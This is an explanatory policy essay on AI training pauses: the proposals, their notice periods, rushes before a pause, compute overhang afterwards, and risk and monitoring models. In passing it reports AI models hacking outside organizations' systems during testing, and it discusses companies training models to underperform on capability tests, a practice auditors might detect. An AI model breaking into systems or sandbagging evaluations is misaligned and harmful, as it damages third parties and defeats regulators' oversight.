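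Other companies' models had also broken into outside organizations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three such cases on July 30, and Meta disclosed one on August 5. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, according to KTVU. Each company had some reason to stop and check its own test environments, but a company that did so alone risked losing customers and researchers to the others. OpenAI's safety rules have allowed for this competitive pressure since 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, they let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

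At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then said they supported Amodei's call to slow the pace. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, as Alberto reported.

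By the end of November OpenAI was asking for shared limits that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed to stop altogether. Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

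## What firms could bring forward before a mandated training pause

Unlike the voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, a law would give developers a deadline to beat. The size of the rush would depend on the notice period and on which step the law restricted. Developers would hurry to start training runs before a ban on new runs, or to release models before a ban on releases. The United States has no law requiring a pause on large training runs, so most of what follows is inferred from the terms of the proposals.

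### The proposals and their notice periods

The best-known proposal dates from March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The pause would have applied to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. An immediate pause would have given the labs no notice, but they kept training and no government imposed a moratorium.

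Later proposals are more detailed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the US government four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies spend all their compute on inference for outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish.
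3. A lag on the models that companies use for AI research, so that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, say, could help develop new ones.
4. A limit on the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, such as 1 percent a month for each company, as estimated by outside assessors.

The group sees a full pause as a stopgap and thinks the government could order one with little preparation, so firms could get very little notice. It is confident that strict limits would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now. Their median estimates for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

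Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. His plan also includes risk assessments before training and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

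The strictest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Sanders calls its pause "immediate" in a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Until then, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune any system that takes at least 10²⁵ operations to train, or deploy any such system not already released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

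The draft SAFE AI Act would take effect much more slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would start only after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could then limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or how fast it increases the inputs it uses to develop frontier models.

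| Proposal | When it would apply | What developers would have reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Immediately | Almost nothing, because there was no notice |
| AI Futures Project's full pause | Possibly at very short notice | Training, and producing data for later training |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days for each new model | Finishing the next model |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | On enactment | Finishing and releasing models |
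| SAFE AI Act | Mostly 18 months after enactment | Large runs, and possibly chip orders |

A bill that takes effect on enactment still gives some notice, because Congress debates it in public. Sanders and Casar's bill is in committee. If it looked likely to pass, developers would have until it became law to finish their work, much as American firms had a month to order machines in 1966.

A waiting period gives developers much less reason to rush than a training pause does. If a model must be 90 days old before it can help with research, finishing it a day earlier lets the company use it a day earlier, whether the company finishes it just before or just after the law takes effect. The start date matters only if the law exempts models finished before it. Developers might instead declare a model finished as early as possible to start the clock, and then improve it during the wait. The law would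 have to specify how much further training restarts the clock.

### How many runs fit into the notice period

Suppose a large training run takes 100 days on a developer's fixed cluster of chips, and the cluster is idle on the day the government announces a pause.

| Notice period | Runs it can complete | If the law exempts runs already begun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | One run, ending 99 days into the pause |
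| 30 days | 0 | One run, ending 70 days into the pause |
| 180 days | 1 | A second run, ending 20 days into the pause |
| 18 months | 5 | A sixth run, ending 52 days into the pause |

A developer that always keeps its cluster busy would have completed the five runs in the last row anyway, so they are not a rush. A long notice period mainly lets more training happen before the rules apply, and developers do extra training only if they can find extra compute.

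An exemption for runs already begun could allow much more than the one extra run in the table. On the last day before the pause, the developer could start ten runs, each on a few chips, and then complete them one after another during the pause. It could also keep extending a single run. To prevent this, the law would need to cap each exempt run's compute or set a date by which the run must end. Requiring 5 percent of the work to be done beforehand, similar to one of the tests for wind farms, would delay the developer by only five days per run.

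With 30 days' notice and no exemption, the developer could plan a shorter run from the start, using 30 percent of the usual compute. If better methods halve the compute needed every four months, as assumed earlier for Anthropic's delay, the model would be about as good as one from a full run with methods seven months older. The developer could instead begin the full run, save the partly trained model when the pause began, and finish the remaining 70 days of training afterward. It would then have the completed model 30 days sooner than if it had started after the pause.

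Sanders and Casar's bill would bar a company from fine-tuning or releasing a model during the pause, so the company would have to finish reinforcement learning and testing, as well as pretraining, before the deadline. If the steps after pretraining took 60 days, it would need 160 days' notice to produce one usable model. Testing would probably be the easiest step to shorten, because a developer can skip a test more easily than it can make its chips faster. A pause meant to improve safety could therefore lead companies to release less thoroughly tested models just before it began. Bills that require approval before release, such as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a similar incentive if they gave companies notice before taking effect.

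If the 100-day run uses 10²⁶ operations at a steady pace, it reaches Sanders and Casar's compute threshold of 10²⁵ after 10 days. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require government testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the testing program would start within 90 days of enactment, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer could stay under that threshold by making its run slightly smaller, which would be cheaper and easier than rushing to meet a deadline.

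### Moving compute from customers to training

A developer that can't get more chips could still train more by serving customers less. Suppose it normally uses 40 percent of its compute for training and research and 60 percent for customers, then reverses those shares during a 180-day notice period. It would do 270 days' worth of its normal training in those 180 days. If the pause also lasts 180 days and stops all training, the extra 90 days' worth would make up for half of the training lost.

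But customers would get a third less compute for six months. A cut that large would have been very expensive in September 2026, when OpenAI was already turning away new subscribers. Customers might also move to another developer and stay there. A company could shift a few percent of its compute more easily than 20 percent, because it would probably reduce free services or slow down responses before it cut off paying customers.

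A rule that reserved minimum shares of compute for uses other than improving capabilities would give developers a strong reason to train before it began. In the AI Futures Project's example, only 5 percent of compute would remain for making models more capable. A developer that now uses 40 percent for this could do as much of that work in one day before the rule as in eight days after it. The group assumes that the published safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which would reduce the eight days to four.

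During the notice period, a developer could also postpone data center repairs, inference improvements and safety studies that need only existing models, and do them during the pause instead. The delay would cost much less than losing customers. It would also be hard to prevent, because the work is legal both before and during the pause.

### Producing data early

Developers increasingly train models on data that other models produce. For example, a model might attempt a million programming problems while software checks the answers and keeps the correct ones. Producing this data is inference, but its purpose is training. The AI Futures Project lists early data production among the biggest weaknesses of its full pause, along with continued improvements in inference efficiency.

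If inference takes 70 percent of the compute in a 100-day reinforcement learning run, a developer that produced all the data beforehand would have only 30 days of work left after the pause. The 70 days saved is an upper limit, because a model in reinforcement learning learns best from its own latest attempts, and older attempts become less useful as it improves. Data produced early is better suited to pretraining or to training a model to imitate good answers.

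Producing data early still requires scarce compute. Thirty days of data production on the developer's cluster can save at most about 30 days of work later, the same as 30 days of training. Producing data is most useful if the notice period is too short to complete a training run, or if the law would make an unfinished model unusable. Storing the data costs little, since a trillion words of text fit on one large hard drive. Data normally loses value as better models appear, but none should appear during a pause that covers all developers.

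What the pause allows affects when developers would produce the data. If the law banned training but allowed all inference, they could produce data throughout the pause and would have little reason to hurry. If it allowed inference only for outside customers, they would have to produce the data beforehand or get it from someone else. An outside company could buy access to the model, have it solve problems and sell the results back. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-produced data or train on records of customers' use.

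The proposal doesn't say what to do about data that developers produce before the pause. A government could forbid training on data produced during the notice period, but investigators would have trouble proving where a particular file came from after a developer had mixed it with other data. They could more easily check how much of its compute the developer had used for internal inference during that period and look for a sudden increase.

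### Signing chip contracts

A pause on training alone gives developers little reason to order chips early, but they would have more reason if the government also restricted data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The policy site PRIA reports that the ban would start on enactment and would also cover upgrades and construction already under way. Developers therefore couldn't protect a project by signing a contract or laying a foundation early. They would gain only by finishing data centers before enactment, which takes much longer than ordering chips.

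The SAFE AI Act might also encourage companies to order chips early. If CAISI limited how fast a company could increase its compute, measured from what it had when the rules began, starting with more would permanently raise the company's limit. For example, a company that started with 100,000 chips and could add 20 percent a year would reach 144,000 after two years. If it bought another 50,000 before the rules began, it would reach 216,000. CAISI could remove this incentive by measuring growth from a date before the bill passed, or by setting the same limit for every company.

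### Why the rush might be small

The leading developers already use almost all the compute they can get, so supply would limit the rush to train before a pause, as in House and Shapiro's theory of temporary tax breaks. A data center takes months or years to bring into use, so very little new capacity could arrive within a 30-day or even a 180-day notice period. Compute could increase by 1 or 2 percent while demand rose far more. Prices for rented chips would probably rise as developers competed for roughly the same number of machines.

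Developers are also already racing each other, so a company that believes it could lose its lead within months probably starts each run as soon as its methods and chips are ready. Starting 60 days earlier would mean using methods 60 days older, which would require about 41 percent more compute for the same result if methods improve at the rate assumed above. That would still be worthwhile if the alternative were a six-month wait, but rushed runs are more likely to fail because of mistakes in code or data.

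Developers must also believe that the pause will happen. The Standard reports that one of President Trump's executive orders rules out requiring licenses before companies release new models. Congress could also postpone or weaken the SAFE AI Act during its 18 months of notice. A developer would be unwise to divert a third of the compute that serves its customers now for a rule that may never apply. Starting a run early is a smaller sacrifice, so a likely but uncertain pause should lead developers to start runs early before it leads them to make large cuts in service.

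These limits would matter less if developers had 18 months' notice. They could add chips, prepare better runs and move compute gradually. However, the increase would be hard to recognize as a rush to beat the pause, because developers are expanding quickly anyway.

### Model releases around the EU's date

The European Union's AI Act provides a small test of whether developers rush releases to gain more time to comply. The Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers had until August 2, 2027, to bring models they had put on the EU market before that date into compliance. Releasing a model one day before the rules began to apply could therefore give a developer two more years to comply, and developers had about a year's notice.

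The dates of the main releases do not suggest a rush. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. If the extra time had been very valuable to OpenAI, it would probably have tried to release its most important model of the year a week earlier. A few releases cannot rule out a small effect, especially among less prominent models, and nobody outside the companies knows which launches they had planned for another month.

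The extra time brought developers little benefit, though. The rules mostly concerned documentation and copyright, plus safety testing and incident reports for the most capable models. The European Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, and most frontier models become outdated well before they are two years old. The case suggests that developers don't rearrange major launches to avoid modest obligations, but it is very weak evidence about what they would do before a ban on training.

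### Ways to limit a rush

| Remedy | Cost in fairness | Cost in legal certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | Interrupts runs that companies began in good faith | Companies can't plan ahead, but the rule is clear once it applies |
| Backdating to the announcement | Companies lose the use of models they trained legally | Nobody knows the rule until the law passes |
| Narrow exemptions for runs under way | Favors companies that happened to be in the middle of a run | Disputes about when a run began and what belongs to it |
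| Triggers that depend on capability | May stop weaker developers because a leader passed the limit | Depends on measurements that companies can dispute or manipulate |

The simplest way to discourage firms from rushing training runs before a pause is to make it take effect immediately. This would cost AI developers less than the 2010 drilling ban cost oil companies, because a developer can save a partly trained model at almost any moment and continue later. The developer loses time but keeps most of the work it has paid for, unless the pause lasts so long that newer methods make the model obsolete. The US government can already act quickly in some cases. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Even if a pause took effect immediately, public debate would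 still give companies notice.

Congress could discourage developers from rushing to start runs before a pause by backdating it. It could announce that a later law would cover every run begun after the day of the announcement. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they committed them, so Congress could not apply the prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill to runs begun before the law passed. It could, however, forbid companies to use or release the resulting models until the pause ended, so a developer would gain little by starting early.

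The main drawback of backdating is that if the law doesn't pass, a company that stopped training on the day of the announcement would have lost months to a rival that ignored it. American firms that held back machine orders in 1966 and 1967 had a similar complaint. Backdating works best if the announcement makes the law almost certain and Congress acts within weeks.

A narrow exemption could cover only runs that had already used half of their planned compute on the day of the announcement, and cap the compute they could still use. In the 100-day example, an exempt run could last at most another 50 days, and firms would gain nothing by starting a new one. But outsiders cannot see when a private run starts, a problem Tech Trenches also raised about Anthropic's delay. A developer could describe a new run as part of an old one, or say it had always planned to use more compute.

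Regulators would therefore need reliable records before they announced a pause. Auditors inside the companies could log when each large run began, how much compute it was due to use and how much it had used. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but if they arrived only after 18 months, when most of the bill's other measures would take effect, they would miss any rush during the notice period. Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times. Independent evaluators like METR could start keeping these records earlier if all the large developers agreed.

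A pause triggered by a model's capabilities has no fixed date, but developers can see their own models approaching the limit. If one company's model triggers a pause for everyone, the leader knows best when the pause will come and can prepare, while its rivals may get no warning. If each company has its own trigger, the leader stops first and the others catch up. This gives the leader less reason to reach the limit quickly but may seem unfair to it. A company might also train its models to do badly on the capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumps. It also warns that a government could abuse judgments about risk more easily than limits on compute, which apply equally to every company.

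Other bills use incidents or immediate danger as triggers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the July breach, which became public just before the bill was introduced, began in such a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. This kind of trigger gives developers no set date before which to rush their training runs, but it could miss the kind of event that makes a pause seem necessary.

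Anthropic's draft bill offers more legal protection. According to CNA, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only a federal judge could then suspend the model. A developer would have days rather than months to react, which is too little time for a large training run. But the judge would rule on whether a particular model is dangerous, so the bill could not be used to pause training across the industry as a precaution.

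## What happens when a training pause ends

A government that prevented a rush before a training pause could still face one afterwards. Developers might have far more compute when the pause ends than when it began. They might also restart slowly, as oil companies did in the Gulf of Mexico while they waited for permits. No government has yet imposed and then lifted a pause on AI training, so the evidence comes from other technologies, economic models and estimates of how long it takes to build compute.

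### The overhang argument

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), which summarizes a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, describes the worry that after a pause AI would advance in one jump instead of gradually. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because chips get faster and cheaper. A six-month pause might slow work on methods slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to test them on, but it would not slow the chips. When the pause ended, every company would rush to train models on hardware that had improved for six months, causing the jump. People who make this argument prefer gradual progress because it lets developers find and fix problems in fairly weak systems before they build much stronger ones.

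A longer pause makes a larger jump possible. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave so much compute unused for training that AI would advance extremely fast once the agreement collapsed. It worries less about this happening after a US-only pause, which it thinks could last only about a year before China caught up.

The size of the jump depends on how much of the lost progress a developer can recover. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes two extremes: a developer that stops for a year could soon return to where it would have been anyway, or it could resume at its old pace and stay a year behind permanently. According to the post, the truth lies somewhere in between, and there are reasons to doubt a full recovery. A very large training run goes better if the developer has recently completed one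 a tenth as large. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research, and a paused developer loses some of these benefits.

A jump also requires the limit on training to disappear suddenly. If a government raised the permitted size of training runs step by step, developers could use their extra compute only gradually.

### The search for precedents

In late 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for other technologies that had jumped ahead after a pause. It reviewed several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of AI Impacts' own case studies. To count, a technology had to show a clear trend, a stop with an outside cause, and then faster growth because some important input had improved in the meantime. The review found no good example.

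The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also grew rapidly after pauses, but those pauses came from technical problems that engineers eventually solved. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the US from 1920 to 1933, was an actual ban, and Americans drank less after it than before.

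Most of the several hundred graphs in the search provide little evidence about what happens after a ban, because few technologies have ever stopped for outside reasons and then been free to resume. The post describes only a handful of such cases.

How far these precedents apply to AI depends partly on whether compute is the main limit on its progress. In the LessWrong discussion of the post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one commenter argued that a technology advances when someone removes whatever currently limits it. Extra aluminum does not produce flying cars, because a lack of aluminum isn't what prevents them. The commenter took "compute overhang" to mean that something other than compute currently limits AI. If so, extra compute would help little until researchers overcame that limit. Engine power, by contrast, was the main limit on the land speed record, and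 it improved during the pause. If compute is the main limit on AI, a pause during which compute accumulates should lead to more catching up than most of the graphs show.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute as the main limit on AI progress and models progress as proportional to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. This result depends on the assumption that software cannot keep improving rapidly without more compute, which the paper acknowledges is contestable. Its measure of compute also includes compute used for experiments. A developer that stops experimenting for a year can learn what it missed only by doing the work later.

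### How much time a developer would recover

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model that puts numbers on this trade-off. It covers a future period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The main assumptions are:

1. A developer's compute doubles every 6 months, even during a pause.
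2. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Growing compute therefore doubles research speed every year.
3. Better models speed up research too, by a factor of ten over the whole period.
4. Without a pause, the whole period takes 18 months. This figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment.

Under the third assumption, progress is slow at first and very fast at the end, with capability reaching the halfway point only after about 15 months. This assumption does not affect the calculated delays, because reaching a given capability takes the same amount of compute-driven research whenever the developer does it.

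Take the research that a developer would do in the first 12 months as one unit. By month $t$ it has done $2^{t/12}-1$ units, which is 1 unit after 12 months and 1.83 after 18, so the finish requires 1.83 units. If the developer stops at month $z$ for $d$ months, it loses the research it would have done in that time and must make it up later. The new finishing month $T$ is given by

$$2^{T/12} = 2^{18/12} + 2^{z/12}\left(2^{d/12}-1\right)$$

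A 12-month pause at the start adds 1 unit to the right side, making it 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, so $T$ is 23.2 months. The developer stops for a year but finishes only about 5 months late. It returns with four times as much compute, works twice as fast as it would have at the start, and finishes in 11 months instead of 18.

If a 12-month pause begins in month 12, the developer loses 2 units, because compute has grown and a year of research is worth twice as much. The right side becomes 4.83 and $T$ is 27.3 months, so the developer finishes about 9 months late. It works faster after this pause too, but has only 6 months' worth of development left to speed up.

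In terms of AI Impacts' two extremes, the developer recovers 56 percent of the lost year after the early pause and 23 percent after the late one. But the first advance after either pause comes 12 months late. A rival could overtake the developer during that year, even if the developer later made up much of the time.

### Risk per month and risk per step

In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause can make development slightly safer. The model divides the risk of losing control of AI into two parts. Risk per month comes from having an AI system of a given capability in use, so it accumulates over time. Risk per step comes from training a stronger system whose behavior nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. A pause stops the steps, but the monthly risk continues because the existing system remains in use.

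Gan adds up the risk from each month and each step into a total $H$, and the chance of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is 1.386, which gives a 75 percent chance. The 75 percent figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Other forecasts are much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

Suppose developers learn nothing about safety during a 12-month pause at the start. The model they already have is fairly safe, with a risk of about 0.2 percent a month, so the year of waiting adds only 0.028 to $H$. Afterwards they have more compute and move through every later level faster, so each dangerous model is in use for less time. This subtracts 0.201 from $H$, while the risk per step doesn't change. Overall, $H$ falls to 1.213, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points to just over 70 percent. If the full-speed risk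 were 10 percent, the same pause would reduce it by only about 1.2 points.

A later pause keeps a more dangerous model in use for the extra year. If the pause begins in month 12.8, it adds as much risk as it removes, and any later pause raises the overall risk. With Gan's formulas, a 12-month pause beginning around month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 83 percent. When Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, an early pause helps less, by 2.3 points, and the turning point moves to month 30.

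Gan stops counting risk when AI reaches the top level, because a system still under control at that point might help keep its successors safe. The benefit of an early pause depends on this assumption, since reaching that level sooner would be much less of an advantage if the danger continued afterwards.

The result also requires the risk per step to stay the same when steps come faster. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study how faster technological development affects the chance of a catastrophe. They find that some growth usually reduces the total risk, because people sooner develop protective technology and become rich enough to pay for safety. But speeding up makes the transition more dangerous if doing experiments twice as fast more than doubles the risk in each month, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

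That condition could reverse the result for an early pause. Suppose that taking a step twice as fast makes it twice as dangerous, and that the rest of Gan's numbers stay the same. Just after the pause, the developer moves twice as fast as it otherwise would have at the same level, and near the end it is still 35 percent faster. The extra risk from moving faster adds about 0.287 to $H$, more than the 0.201 the developer saves. The pause then raises the chance of catastrophe by almost 3 percentage points. Nobody has measured how speed affects the danger of a step, so we cannot tell from the model whether an overhang would be harmful.

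In the model, the speed of the restart matters far less than what developers learn during the pause. If they move their research compute to safety work for the first 12 months and then develop AI at the original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. The 15 percent figure depends on Gan's assumption that each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's guess about what a year of delay could achieve, so the rate is no better supported than the guess.

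A government could avoid a jump by limiting the share of compute that developers use for research when the pause ends. In the same calculation, compute quadruples during the year, so a developer would need only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow its original path exactly one year late. Capping research at an eighth would prevent any catching up, and the rest of the compute could go to customers or safety research.

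### Why an international pause weakens

Growing compute also makes it harder for countries to trust each other during a pause. The companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), considers a leading country and a rival about 6 months behind. If both stop, the gap between their best models stays the same. But if the rival secretly resumes training, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a violation and respond.

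Inspectors must therefore work faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. In Gan's example, by month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, so they would no longer agree to cooperate. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries instead commit to the same safety research, and each can check that the other does it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

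These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, such as how much each country cares about controlling AI. The shrinking time to respond has a firmer basis because it follows directly from growing compute. If compute doubled every 3 months, the agreement in the example would last only 10.9 months. This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040.

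### Whether compute would keep growing

The large jumps in these models occur only if compute keeps doubling every 6 months while nobody may train larger AI models. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated how long developers need to obtain more compute.

| Source of extra compute | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
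| Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center | 1 to 3 years |
| Building a large power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Some projects are much faster. The AI company xAI built a data center for more than 100,000 chips in 122 days.

Almost all of the compute added during a six-month pause would come from orders and construction that began earlier. If developers stopped ordering chips on the first day, deliveries would therefore continue until about the last day, and the gap would appear just as training restarted. In Gan's model, a six-month pause at the start delays the finish by 2.4 months if compute keeps growing. If developers ordered nothing during the pause, compute would stay flat for the six months after it, and the delay would be about 5.5 months. An order freeze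 would therefore eliminate most of the catching up, even though it would hardly change the amount of compute at the restart.

A five-year pause is very different, because companies would have to decide on most of the new compute during the pause. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, which would require new power plants and chip factories. Epoch AI doubts that investors would pay for such an expansion all at once, even without a pause. It expects them to increase investment roughly tenfold at a time and check the returns before continuing. It also expects each tenfold increase to add about a year to lead times. During a long pause, the returns would have to come from existing models.

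The table applies Gan's formula to different amounts of growth. Each pause begins at the start, and compute resumes doubling every 6 months once the pause ends.

| Length of pause | Growth of compute during the pause | Development time after the pause | Delay to the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4-fold | 11 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 14 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | None | 18 months | 12 months |
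| 5 years | 1,000-fold | 1 month | 43 months |
| 5 years | 10-fold | 8 months | 50 months |

If the industry keeps growing throughout a five-year pause, a result that would otherwise take 18 months takes only one month once the pause ends. This is the extreme jump that people worry about with long pauses, but it is also the least plausible row in the table, because the industry would have to grow a thousandfold while barred from training better models.

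Growth may also be slower than Gan assumes even without a pause. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and that this value was growing about 2.2-fold a year, compared with fourfold growth in Gan's model. The amount of compute grew faster than its value because chips do more calculation per dollar each year. But if the amount grew only 2.2-fold a year, and full-speed development still took 18 months, a 12-month pause at the start would delay the finish by about 7 months instead of 5.

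### Whether firms would stop ordering chips

In 1966–67 firms had reason to delay ordering machines because the return of the tax credit would make them cheaper. The end of a training pause would probably make chips more expensive, because every developer would want more compute on the same day. A developer that trusted the end date would try to have its chips in place by then. If chips took six months to arrive, it would have to order them at the start of a six-month pause. A short pause with a credible end therefore gives developers little reason to freeze orders, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic did so during their brief pauses in 2026.

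A chip that arrives early in a five-year pause must pay for itself through inference, since it will be old by the time training resumes. At the start of such a pause, inference might not earn enough. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45 percent of a developer's compute, so giving them all of it would give them 2.2 times as much. Gan assumes that the value of inference rises with the square root of the compute behind it, which means that one more chip would earn about a third less than before. If it had earned 60 percent of its price per year, it would now earn 40 percent, just enough to match the earlier guess at the yearly cost of owning an AI chip, and some developers would stop ordering more.

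Demand could also grow during the pause, because many companies have yet to adopt existing AI and cheaper inference would encourage them to. But if compute doubled again with no better models and no new demand, an extra chip's earnings would fall by another 29 percent, and orders would have to slow until demand caught up. AI Impacts notes that racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines improved whether or not anyone was trying to break the land speed record. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a long pause could slow their improvement.

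Investors might withdraw before developers had time to find new customers. Peter McCluskey, a private investor, estimated the damage in a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. In his scenario, an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028, and spending on training falls by 90 percent. Cheaper compute encourages more inference, which partly offsets this. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, immediately falls by 27.8 percent, chip companies by 56 percent and the leading AI developers by 69 percent. A year later, chip companies are still down by half.

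This is one person's estimate and depends heavily on its assumptions. McCluskey assumes, for example, that investors in 2028 would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040. The estimated fall in the index ranges from 19 to 36 percent, depending on how important AI is to the economy and how much of its value requires new training runs. The estimate changes little whether the pause lasts one year or four. Even a much smaller fall could affect the supply of compute, because a chipmaker whose shares had lost half their value would find it harder to finance a factory that takes five years to build.

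McCluskey expects AI businesses' revenue to stall in 2028 and then grow by a third in 2029. It would reach $1.22 trillion, up from $930 billion in 2027 but below the $2.43 trillion expected without a pause. If compute grew only as much as this revenue, it would rise by about 31 percent from 2027 to 2029. In Gan's model, development after the pause would then take 16.5 months instead of 18, so there would be almost no overhang. It would take 6.5 months if compute had kept doubling every 6 months.

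The less a pause hurts inference demand and investors' confidence, the more compute developers accumulate during it and the faster they can advance afterwards. A pause that frightened investors away would be more expensive, but it would leave a much smaller compute overhang and give rival countries more time to detect a secret training run.

### What could delay the restart

Governments seldom lift a ban completely. AI Impacts gives the example of experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, which the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted in 1974. The next year, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Scientists have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt. After an AI pause, developers might likewise need approval for each large run.

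Waiting for approval after a pause would have much the same effect as a longer pause. The first Gulf drilling permit came four and a half months after the ban ended. If developers had to wait that long after a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's model, they would finish 7.7 months late instead of 5.2. Their compute would keep growing while they waited, so the eventual jump would be larger. A short pause might not delay the next big run at all if developers could keep preparing during it, since participants in the 2023 debate generally thought that companies needed more than six months of preliminary work before that run.

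Fear of a second pause could make developers speed up some investments and delay others. A training run takes months, so a developer that expected another pause would want to start at once and finish while training was legal. A data center or chip factory takes years to build and must earn money for years afterwards, so the same fear would be a reason to wait. AI Impacts thinks investors would have good reason to fear a second pause, because the political coalition that won the first would still exist when it ended. A restart might therefore begin with a burst of training on existing chips, followed by a shortage of new ones.

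Developers might also wait for better methods. If these halve the required compute every four months, as assumed earlier for Anthropic's delay, a run that would take 10 months if started today would take less than 6 if started about 3 months from now. The developer would finish in about 9 months instead of 10. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only for runs that would take longer than about 6 months if started today. A 100-day run would always finish later if it started later, so a developer racing its rivals would have no reason to delay it.

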